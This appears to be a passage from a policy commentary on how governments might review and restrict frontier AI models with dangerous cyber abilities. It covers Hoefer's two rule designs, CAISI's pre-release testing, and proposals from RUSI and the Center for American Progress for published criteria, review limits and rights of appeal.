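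Officials writing a public rule would have to decide what it should prevent, and Hoefer describes two options. Under the first, the government acts only if a model adds to what attackers can already do. This spares models whose abilities are common elsewhere, but it requires officials to keep track of every rival model in the world. Under the second, the government acts on any model with a dangerous ability, even if attackers can already get that ability elsewhere. This is simpler to administer and guards against acting too late, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. It would also cover almost every frontier model.

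The first option seems better for closed models, because a developer can still tighten a classifier or withdraw access if a judgement turns out to be wrong. Waiting too long is a more serious worry with open weights, because nobody can recall them. In the case of the Amazon report, the first option would probably have led to a repaired classifier and no suspension, provided that CAISI had repeated Anthropic's comparison itself. CAISI already tests frontier models before release under agreements with the main developers. According to Hoefer, a published standard linking CAISI's findings to particular restrictions is missing.

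The government should keep its classified hacking tests secret, because developers could train their models on them and the questions might give attackers ideas. It could still publish who decides, what kind of result triggers a review, how long a review may last and how a company can challenge it. RUSI's commentary also argues that the state should follow the security principles that developers apply to users. It asks whether a cyber review needs at least 30 days or whether that was just the period that could be negotiated, and whether the government's access is limited to the ability being tested.

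Models improve faster than formal standards can be written. RUSI therefore proposes agreeing first on a minimum of shared definitions, review criteria and requirements for becoming a trusted partner, and leaving formal standards for later. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further by providing for temporary powers to restrict a model, compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court. Excluded users need some of the same protection. A right of appeal for developers would not have helped ENISA, which had no published criteria to meet and no decision addressed to it that it could contest.
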